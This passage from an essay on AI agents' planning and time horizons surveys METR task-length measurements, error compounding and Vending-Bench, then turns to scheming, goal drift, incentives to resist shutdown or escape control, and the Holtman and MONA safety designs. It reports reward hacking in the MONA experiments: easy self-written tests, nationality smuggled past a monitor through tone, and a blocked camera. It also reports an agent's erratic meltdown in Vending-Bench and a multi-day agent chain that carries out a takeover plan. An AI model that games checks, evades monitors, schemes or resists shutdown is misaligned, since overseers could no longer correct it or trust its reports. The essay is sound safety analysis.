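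*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes how the network refines its plan, which is a set of paths for the boxes and so has no fixed number of steps. The agent solves more puzzles when it gets extra computing steps before it has to move, because they keep it from making a greedy push before the plan has settled. It also "paces", using up moves in a way that gives the plan time to form. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces much of the mechanism, including how the network represents its future moves and builds the plan.

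An agent that learns by trial and error can have a planning depth of zero, but this one evidently plans ahead. How an agent learned therefore does not reliably show whether it plans, and this also applies to the ravens that used stones to get food.

### Rhymes and reasoning in language models

A language model writes a poem one token at a time, so it could in principle reach the end of a line before representing a rhyme. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave it a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Before it wrote the first word of the new line, its activity contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".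 In the original line, the model represented its target rhyme seven words ahead, and that target influenced the words leading up to it.

Researchers have since looked for the same kind of planning in models whose weights anyone can download. *What's the plan?* (2026) requires evidence that a model represents a goal word in advance and that this representation influences the words leading up to it. It reports evidence of planning in 23 models of various sizes.

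Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more sceptical. They tested three families of models, and in all of them a probe could detect the coming rhyme from the activity at the end of the first line, more clearly in larger models. But when they altered that activity, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote a different rhyme. The others kept relying on the rhyme word in the first line. They seem to look back at "grab it" when they need a rhyme, in which case the information at the line break is only a by-product. Using probes alone, researchers would have mistaken most of these models' use of memory for planning.

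Language models seem to plan only a short distance ahead in ordinary reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict the next eight tokens from models' internal activity as they wrote out their reasoning. The probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy generally fell after that. It held up further ahead only in tasks with a regular pattern, such as working out whether a count is odd or even.

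This may underestimate how far ahead the models plan, because a plan need not specify exact words. A barrister can know what she will argue in ten minutes without knowing the eighth word of her next sentence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed a model's internal activity for its future actions. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, had four possible moves, and the probe identified its next move 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For up to four moves ahead, the probe worked better on activity recorded after the model had reasoned in writing, but for longer sequences it worked better on activity recorded beforehand. Reasoning may make the next few moves clearer in the model's activity while making the rough route beyond them less clear.

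An agent can plan further ahead than its network looks ahead internally, because it can write the plan down. Writing each token of a project schedule might require only a little internal lookahead, even if the schedule covers many months. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment with agents that used software tools to work on data. Agents that wrote a full plan first, and revised it only when necessary, were as accurate as those that planned one step at a time, and used one-third to one-half as many tokens.

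How far ahead an agent can plan may depend on its memory. Some agents plan by simulating the future with a learned model of their surroundings. Chen and colleagues report a comparison in which the length of a useful simulation depended on how much of the past the model could effectively use. The model gradually lost information about where things were, so it could not reliably simulate going out and coming back.

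### What METR's time horizon measures

The most widely quoted horizon for AI agents is METR's, which is based on the length of task a model can complete. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve that can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The value of h is the model's 50% *task-completion time horizon*.

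A horizon of four hours means that the model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. The model itself may take ten minutes or all night. The horizon also does not measure how far ahead the model plans. Converting 600 files to a new format might take a person a whole day but require planning only a few steps ahead for each file, while a chess problem that takes the same person five minutes might require looking nine moves ahead.

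| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR (January 2026), *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced a new set of tasks. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, according to METR (March 2026), *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic (June 2026), *When AI builds itself*.

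In the January table, horizons doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Measuring it requires enough tasks that the model fails, and METR has few left that are too hard for the best models. In June METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust. It does not appear to have published a horizon for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The latest figures therefore show that horizons have passed about two working days, but not by how much.

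Chen and colleagues treat the growth as something METR has "measured and reported", not as a law. They doubt whether tasks are comparable across generations of models, and whether times on test tasks carry over to messier work. Others also can't easily check the trend, because three of the most widely used tests of agents, SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, were originally published without data on how long their tasks take people.

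### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent performs each step of a task correctly with probability p, one uncorrected mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. Its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. The number of steps it can finish half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If a task requires every step to succeed and steps fail independently, an agent with 99 per cent reliability per step has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent reliability, it has the same chance of finishing 693 steps. The second agent would score only slightly higher on a test of single steps, but it can handle tasks ten times as long. If the agent must finish 80 per cent of the time, it can manage only 22 steps at 99 per cent reliability.

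Upreti and colleagues cite a test called TRIP-Bench, in which some tasks took more than 150 uses of software tools and agents succeeded on fewer than 10 per cent of the hardest ones. If a task took exactly 150 uses, an agent that got each use right 98.5 per cent of the time would complete the task only about 10 per cent of the time.

If the failure rate λ stays the same throughout a task, the chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt). The 50% horizon is then 0.693/λ and the 80% horizon is 0.223/λ, so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon for any λ. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a constant failure rate roughly fits METR's early data.

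A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 badly. On METR's older set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. With a constant failure rate, a model with the same 50% horizon would complete 94% of 27-minute tasks instead of 80%, and a model with the same 80% horizon would complete only 9% of tasks that take nearly five hours instead of 50%.

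One explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. For example, a model might have a 50% horizon of 40 minutes on one kind of task and 60 hours on another, with a constant failure rate for each. If each kind made up half of all tasks, the model would complete 81% of 27-minute tasks and 48% of those that take 4 hours 49 minutes. These rates are very close to what METR found, but a single horizon would not describe the model's performance on either kind of task.

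The same ratio could also occur if models tend to fail early in a task and become more reliable once past the difficult part. Two points on a curve aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and METR's estimate of the 50% horizon was itself very uncertain. But the mismatch does show that a model's reliability on short tasks can't be worked out from its 50% horizon. For work that must be done correctly four times out of five, the 80% horizon of 27 minutes is the more useful figure.

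### Experiments on long execution

Tests of long tasks usually combine planning, knowledge and execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated execution by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. Each model received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, it had to look up the numbers for some of the words and add them to a running total.

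Models that were almost perfect at first still became less accurate as the turns went on, though larger models lasted for more turns. The decline came partly from the growing length of the text and partly from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new errors, even though the scoring counted only whether each new addition was right. Larger models still had this problem, but letting models reason before answering largely fixed it. In a separate test, GPT-5 with reasoning could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

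These results suggest that the failure rate can rise during a task, because errors lead to more errors. This would raise the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons. If the failure rate grew in proportion to time, for example, the ratio would be 0.57. Still, the experiment does not conflict with the ratio of 0.09 for Opus 4.5, because METR averages over many kinds of task, while Sinha and colleagues used only one.

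Simulated businesses test agents over much longer periods. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs introduced in 2025, an agent runs a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of two dollars. Chen and colleagues report that runs could exceed 20 million tokens, about 100 times the context window in the earlier example. The more capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes had a "meltdown", from which it rarely recovered. In one meltdown, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly treated the business as closed, then tried to report the continuing fee to the FBI.

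The meltdowns were not clearly linked to the context window filling up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them. Some runs went well and others disastrously, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that errors were not independent. This variation alone is not strong evidence, since a constant failure rate would also end some runs early and leave others unaffected. The inability to recover is more informative, because once the record contained the false statement that the business had closed, every later step could build on it, much as the inserted errors led to more errors in the adding task.

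Newer models have done better. According to figures Google published when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model turned 500 dollars into about 5,500 on average over a simulated year in a later version of the test. GPT-5.1 ended with about 1,500.

An agent that repairs its mistakes can complete much longer tasks than one that makes as many but leaves them uncorrected. If an agent errs on 1 per cent of steps but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1 per cent of steps do lasting damage. The length of task it can finish half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693.

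Models do not repair their reasoning very reliably without an outside check. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison in which a model that answered 66 per cent of questions correctly fixed 26.8 per cent of its errors, while one that answered 94 per cent correctly fixed only 16.7 per cent. The stronger model was still left with far fewer errors, but its errors were harder for it to fix. Software tasks provide many outside checks, because a program either runs or crashes. The need for such checks may be one reason to expect shorter horizons in work where mistakes stay hidden, such as planning a company's strategy.

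### Where the extra horizon is carried

When a task is too long to fit in the context window, an agent needs a way to carry information from the early steps to the later ones. Chen and colleagues' survey describes four places where this can happen.

| Place | How it extends the task | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The whole history stays in the text that the model reads | The model uses information in the middle of a long text less reliably |
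| External memory | The agent writes notes and looks them up later | Outdated or irrelevant notes get in the way |
| Weights | Training builds in knowledge, or skill at choosing what to keep | Changes require more training, and people find the contents hard to inspect |
| Harness | A program summarises past work, divides up the task and retries failed steps | A summary leaves out a detail that a later step needs |

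Notes can extend an agent's memory depth without making it much better at using what it has stored. In one test that Chen and colleagues describe, seven memory systems had to answer questions about facts that had changed over time, which meant working out which information was current. Their average accuracy was 27.9 per cent. In another test, memory became unreliable as irrelevant sessions accumulated, long before the store was full.

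It is unclear how much an agent's horizon depends on the model and how much on the harness. Chen and colleagues write in their survey that it is often the harness that limits how long a task an agent can complete, since the same model can finish longer tasks with a better harness. But they also say that nobody has yet done the controlled comparison that would settle the question. They report that harnesses that split tasks into smaller and smaller parts can make agents worse, because the instructions for a part may no longer match what the agent needs when it reaches that part.

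Such a comparison would run several models in several harnesses, on tasks of many lengths, to see whether changing the model or the harness affects the horizon more. Until that is done, it is safest to treat METR's figures as horizons of a model together with its harness. We would likewise measure the medical student's horizon together with her phone, since she might miss Friday's exam without its reminder.

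### Whether AI agents can widen their own horizons

Pezzulo and Levin accept that AI systems can solve problems flexibly, but think these systems don't enlarge their light cones the way living things do. Living things find new ways to reach existing goals when circumstances change, and find new problems and goals to pursue. Pezzulo and Levin write that these abilities "remain largely unparalleled in current AI systems".

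Pezzulo and Levin's explanation is that life is autonomous from the start. An organism has to keep itself alive, so it constantly acts, learns from the results and repairs itself, and its parts are small agents that do the same. By contrast, engineers have mostly trained AI on data they selected, with rewards and tasks they defined. Neural networks also tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that this is changing as systems learn more from their own actions and harnesses become more autonomous.

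METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes about half the time. It rose from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours in three years, a factor of more than 270, and no animal lineage has changed that quickly. But people set these tasks, so a longer horizon does not mean that a model has found new goals. Engineers also produced most of the increase by building new models, not by leaving one model to improve.

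The second objection is weaker than it looks. Pezzulo and Levin themselves say that most species expand their abilities mostly through evolution. A squirrel's instinct for hoarding, for example, evolved over many generations. If we credit living things with abilities gained this way, it seems fair to compare them with successive generations of models. Models differ more from people and some other animals, which also gain new abilities within one lifetime.

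AI agents have begun, in a limited way, to reuse what they learned in earlier tasks. Chen and colleagues describe Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft and saved the programs it wrote for one task to use in later ones. Its library of skills grew while the weights of its language model stayed the same. But a library helps only if the agent can tell which attempts worked, because saved failures make later attempts worse. Many developers claim that their agents improve with experience, but Chen and colleagues found fewer than a dozen papers with tests designed to check such claims.

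A direct test would be to give two copies of an agent, with the same weights and harness, the same series of projects over several months. One copy would keep its notes and saved programs, and the other would lose them after each project. Every few weeks, both would attempt new tasks of known length. If the horizon of the copy with notes kept growing while the other's stayed flat, the agent would have lengthened its own horizon through experience. To meet Pezzulo and Levin's full standard, it would also have to start taking on problems that nobody had given it.

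## What short and long horizons mean for an artificial agent's goals

An agent's ability to complete long tasks is separate from how far ahead it cares about outcomes. A translator can spend a year on a novel without caring whether anybody reads it, and someone who worries about the climate in 2100 may be unable to finish a tax return. METR's task-completion horizon measures only the ability to complete long tasks. A model that can do 16 hours of skilled work may or may not have goals about anything that happens after it hands in the result.

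### How training limits the future

Reinforcement learning limits how much future rewards count in two ways. The discount factor shrinks later rewards, and the end of a training episode cuts them off. Suppose an agent collects gold coins in ten-minute episodes, acting once a second with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. At the start, a coin collected in the last second has about 0.2 per cent of the weight of a coin collected immediately, and a coin found after the episode ends has none.

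These limits apply to the training, and the agent it produces may not share them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) uses a similar coin collector as an example in *Scheming AIs*. An agent that wants as many coins as possible within ten minutes could get the same score as one that wants as many as possible over all time, so training could produce either.

Carlsmith defines an episode as the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can be longer than six months. Developers often use the word more loosely, for a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and may wrongly assume that training gives the model no incentive to consider what happens after the game or conversation ends.

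Suppose that each day an agent can either take 1 point or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Its developers treat each day as an episode and train it with an algorithm that ignores rewards on later days. Carlsmith reports that David Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in a situation like this in 2020. Agents trained with one common method learned to take the point. But agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave points to the next day's agent almost 90 per cent of the time under certain settings.

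Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the rewards that have followed it. An agent that often gives points away also often starts the day with 10 points from the day before, so the estimated value of giving can become high, even though taking would earn one more point on any given day. The agent therefore learned to provide for the next day although the algorithm ignored future rewards.

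### Whether a goal can outlast the episode

Some people try to influence what happens a trillion years from now, even though evolution never selected humans for effects that distant. Carlsmith takes this as a sign that training could also give an AI goals that extend beyond the training episode.

One reason to expect an agent's goals to outlast its tasks is that a time limit is an extra thing to learn. The goal "solve this maths problem" includes no time limit, so a model given five minutes to work on it might still care afterwards whether somebody solves it. A model could also learn a limit in the wrong unit. If every training task ended after 100 clicks, it might learn to care about the next 100 clicks, which could take a minute or, if it had to wait for email replies between clicks, a year.

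On the other hand, training doesn't directly reward a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and penalises it if this reduces its reward now. A model that spent its five minutes writing to future mathematicians would get a low score. Developers can also offer the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and train it to refuse.

That works less well once the model understands its training. If its goal is to get coins forever, it might refuse the trade so that the developers don't change that goal. Carlsmith calls a model a *schemer* if it tries to get high reward in training so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later. A schemer must have a goal that extends beyond the episode, understand its training, and believe that doing well in training is a good way to gain power.

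Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make lasting goals somewhat more likely, partly because the model gets more practice at thinking about distant consequences. But he calls part of this view a hazy intuition, and points out that even a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion.

Developers might also create lasting goals deliberately. A company that wants a model to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year to score each attempt, so it might reward actions that look likely to be profitable. But whoever judges those actions can't see next year's results, so they may be unable to tell whether the model's goal is to make a profit honestly or by any means.

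### Habits with distant effects

A model can also help bring about distant outcomes without having any goal about them, as a squirrel may when it buries a nut. Suppose a coding agent copies every file before editing it because, in training, the runs in which it made copies ended better several hours later. The copies may save a user's work next week even if the agent never thinks that far ahead.

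Carlsmith expects even somewhat superhuman AIs to rely partly on habits like this, because habits are quick and work well in familiar conditions. A bond trader with good rules of thumb can outperform one who reasons through every trade, although the same rules might fail in another market.

He also gives the example of a model that refuses to help build a bomb. The developers want it to refuse even if the bomb wouldn't go off for ten years, but they may train it only on short conversations. The refusal can prevent harm years later whether the model cares about the future victims or has merely learned to refuse questions about bombs.

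An observer could apply the test suggested earlier for dogs and change only the distant outcome. For instance, the coding agent's user could say that the disk with the copies will be erased before anybody can use them. If the agent still makes copies, it may be acting from habit, or it may doubt what the user said.

A model scheming towards a distant goal would behave well for as long as it thought good behaviour was useful, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence that a model has no such goal. Behaviour that serves a distant outcome is also weak evidence of a distant goal, because an agent may act that way out of habit. Whether the cause is a goal or a habit doesn't always matter to the people affected, since an agent that hoards computing power out of habit uses up just as much of it as one that hoards it for a distant goal.

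### Time preference inside a language model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for time preferences in the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model that answers without first reasoning in writing. They gave it choices between short-term and long-term options, then used probes, activation patching and a related method to find which parts of the network affected its choice.

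The methods identified the same layers, 17 to 35, in the middle and upper part of the network, and most of them singled out one component of layer 24. Time horizons from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters in the model's activity. This range collapsed into a preference for either the short-term or the long-term option at the point where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The same layers also encoded how reliable a chain of reasoning was, so they are not specific to time.

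Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tried to change the preference by adding a pattern associated with long-term choices to the model's activity. Doing this at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. A model that had been equally likely to give either answer would then give the long-term one about 77 per cent of the time. The probes worked best at layer 26, but changing the activity there had much less effect, so the layer where a preference is easiest to detect may be a poor place to change it. Adding the pattern even more strongly made the model's writing worse, and the researchers call their evidence for this kind of control "suggestive".

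They also gave language models a standard questionnaire about choosing between money now and money later. People's answers gave a discount rate k of about 0.013, while the models' rates were below 0.005. In the hyperbolic formula used for K.C. and other people, the typical person's rate makes 100 dollars in 100 days worth about 43 dollars now, and the models' rates make it worth more than 66.

Another test gives reason to doubt that this is patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the small Qwen model 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and gave it a deadline. With deadlines of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger one 47 to 53 per cent of the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and hardly at all on whether the larger sum was 100,000 or 500,000 dollars.

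Of the 29 other models tested, only leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose sensibly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A model may not be using the dates properly, so a low discount rate doesn't show that the model cares about the future.

*Utility Engineering* (2025), which elicits language models' preferences and calculates utilities from them, also examines temporal discounting. It argues that the models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases from their training. The Qwen result is a reason to test that claim separately for choices about time, and to test whether a model's stated preferences match its behavior over a long task.

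### Goals that change during a task

An agent may not keep the goal it starts with. *Technical Report* (2025) defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to depart over time from the goal in its original instructions. The researchers ran agents over more than 100,000 tokens. Sometimes the environment contained competing goals, and sometimes the researchers first gave the agents another goal to pursue as a means to the original one.

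All the agents tested drifted more from their original goals when they had to adapt over a long period and when something was pushing them toward another goal. One cause seems to be that agents increasingly continue the patterns in their recent text as it grows longer. An agent that has spent hours on a subgoal may keep pursuing it simply because most of the text describes it.

Newer agents are better at keeping their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models had to maximise a hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation, and they mostly kept to that goal even under pressure to deviate from it. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. Mistakes inserted in the adding task had a similar effect.

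These results suggest that an agent's goal depends on the text it is reading as well as on its training. Drift is a fault for a user who wants a long project finished, but it may also offer some protection, because an agent that can't keep a goal for long would struggle to carry out a long deception. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that this protection will weaken as agents get better at keeping their goals.

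### Why distant goals could make agents harder to control

Suppose an agent produces one unit of work per step and can spend ten steps acquiring a second computer that doubles its output. Over N steps, it produces N units without the computer and 2(N − 10) with it, so the computer is worth acquiring only if N is greater than 20. An agent that counts only the next 15 steps has no reason to acquire it, but one that counts the next 1,000 can nearly double its output.

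Avoiding shutdown also becomes more valuable to an agent as its horizon lengthens, because it can't work toward its goals once it is switched off. Resources and continued operation are useful for many different goals, and a longer horizon gives the agent more time to benefit from them. An agent can therefore have reason to seek both without fearing shutdown or wanting power for its own sake.

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, apply a similar argument to AI systems that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If people train such a system to maximise its reward but might withhold it at some point, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it can. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

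They also think that testing is unlikely to reveal these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers might have to give a system the chance to escape human control to find out whether it would. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

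This argument is strong if such an agent would pursue its goal consistently, could work out how to keep control of its reward, and would have an opportunity to act. It is weaker for agents that drift or rely mostly on habits, but this is only slightly reassuring because developers are working to make agents more consistent and capable.

A ban would also need a way to identify the agents it covers. Task length is a poor guide, because an agent that finishes a job in a minute could have goals that extend over the next century. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Inspectors could observe those sequences more easily than goals, but a short sequence can still do great harm.

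Carlsmith describes strong pressures to build agents that take the long term into account. Companies want profits next year as well as today. People also don't want AI systems to cause harm long after a task is over, for example by poisoning the drinking water a century from now. An agent that cared only about the next hour would have no reason of its own to avoid such harm, so someone else would have to guard against it.

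### Holtman's short-horizon planner

One way to keep an agent's horizon short is to make it plan in a world that ends soon. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes such an agent, which works as follows:

1. The agent records what happens after each of its actions.
2. It uses the record to learn a model that predicts the effects of possible actions.
3. It builds an imaginary world that starts from the present situation, follows the learned model and stops after N steps.
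4. It finds the plan with the highest expected reward in that world.
5. It carries out the plan's first action in the real world, then builds a new imaginary world and plans again.

The agent can run forever, but it never plans more than N steps ahead. It plans in an imaginary world that ends after N steps, a deliberate inaccuracy since the real world continues. Holtman argues that this makes the agent easier to oversee, because it won't work to develop abilities that would help it only after N steps. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future would also have no immediate effect on safety. If people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its inability to plan further ahead.

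An agent with this limit can still have a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose N is 40, the agent again produces one unit per step, and it predicts that people will switch it off at step 50. At the start, the shutdown is beyond its horizon. By step 20, the agent is planning as far as step 60, so it would lose the last ten units if it were shut down. If it could prevent the shutdown in five steps, it would gain by doing so. But if prevention took 20 steps or more, it would never try, because once the expected loss was large enough to justify the effort, too few steps would remain. A short horizon is therefore most useful against plans that need long preparation.

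Holtman proposes a separate safeguard, in which an agent with a stop button plans as if the button did nothing. The agent then has no direct reason to protect itself from the button, but it may still have an indirect one. In Holtman's example, an agent whose goal is to make paperclips might threaten people into helping, and block access to the button to make the threat more convincing. Holtman gives a mathematical design but does not test it in experiments, and the safeguard also depends on how accurately the agent learns to predict the world.

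### MONA's one-step training

Holtman's design limits how far ahead the agent plans when it acts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", instead limits how far ahead rewards count in the agent's training. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent gets a high reward in a way its developers would not want. MONA is meant to prevent hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved rewards later.

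Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for the reward it brings immediately and for all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces it only for

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can thus learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. It has nothing to gain from setting up a trick that pays off on a later step.

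Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments designed to make such tricks possible.

In a coding task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned reward for correct tests, even if they were too easy, and for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it had not written.

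In a loan task, the model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then use only the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the nationality through its tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's more critically. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

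The third test used a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in both, which raised its score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped. As the researchers lengthened the training horizon, agents became more likely to block the camera.

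These results are good evidence that MONA can remove an incentive for tricks that take several steps. They are less informative about long real-world tasks, because both language-model tests had only two steps and the researchers knew which trick to look for.

The overseer's judgement must also be independent of the outcome. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application. The model again learned to hide the nationality, this time in a way that influenced the copy.

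### Lost usefulness

An overseer may reject a brilliant action because it looks like a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" by AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, so MONA would probably not have taught it. But MONA can still produce better plans than people could write, because recognising a good plan is often easier than inventing one.

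Developers can also compromise by training the agent to plan a few steps ahead. In the grid, this helped the agent do well when the overseer's judgement was poor, but longer horizons made cheating more likely. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and fix reward hacking. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so developers may need to reconsider that advice.

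MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the coding task, a model could write a program that simply contained the expected answers. The same problem arises if developers make each step too long, because an agent that can act for a whole day before anyone judges its work can do a lot of harm in one step.

### Long-run effects from short-run agents

Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally within a year but doesn't know how. She asks an AI that cares only about immediate reward to suggest her next move, and rewards it if the suggestion seems good. If she is good enough at judging suggestions, the AI might help her reach the goal without caring what happens a year from now.

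An agent with a short horizon could still be useful, but its actions can have long-lasting effects. Its plans are only as safe as the judgement of the overseer who approves them. If the AI can persuade her to reward bad suggestions, she may get plans that look good but fail or cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their training method, MONA, leaves the agent an incentive to manipulate the overseer's present approval.

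Training with a short horizon also doesn't guarantee that the finished agent has one. Language models learn to predict one token at a time but can write coherent paragraphs, and a model might have acquired lasting goals earlier in its training. MONA removes one incentive to pursue distant outcomes, but others may remain.

Memory can let a series of agents with short horizons carry out a long plan. Suppose a company runs a new agent each day for a year. Each one reads the previous day's notes, does a day's work and writes notes for the next. None of them needs to care about next month. But if the notes contain a plan to take over a market, and the company rewards each agent for that day's progress on it, together they may carry it out. The chain would be like a group of cells building a limb that none of them can represent.

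If one agent in the chain drifted from its instructions, later agents might copy the new goal from its notes, as the stock-trading agents did. A person who checked only how far ahead each agent planned would miss both the year-long plan and the change to it. She would also need to read the notes and find out who had approved them.
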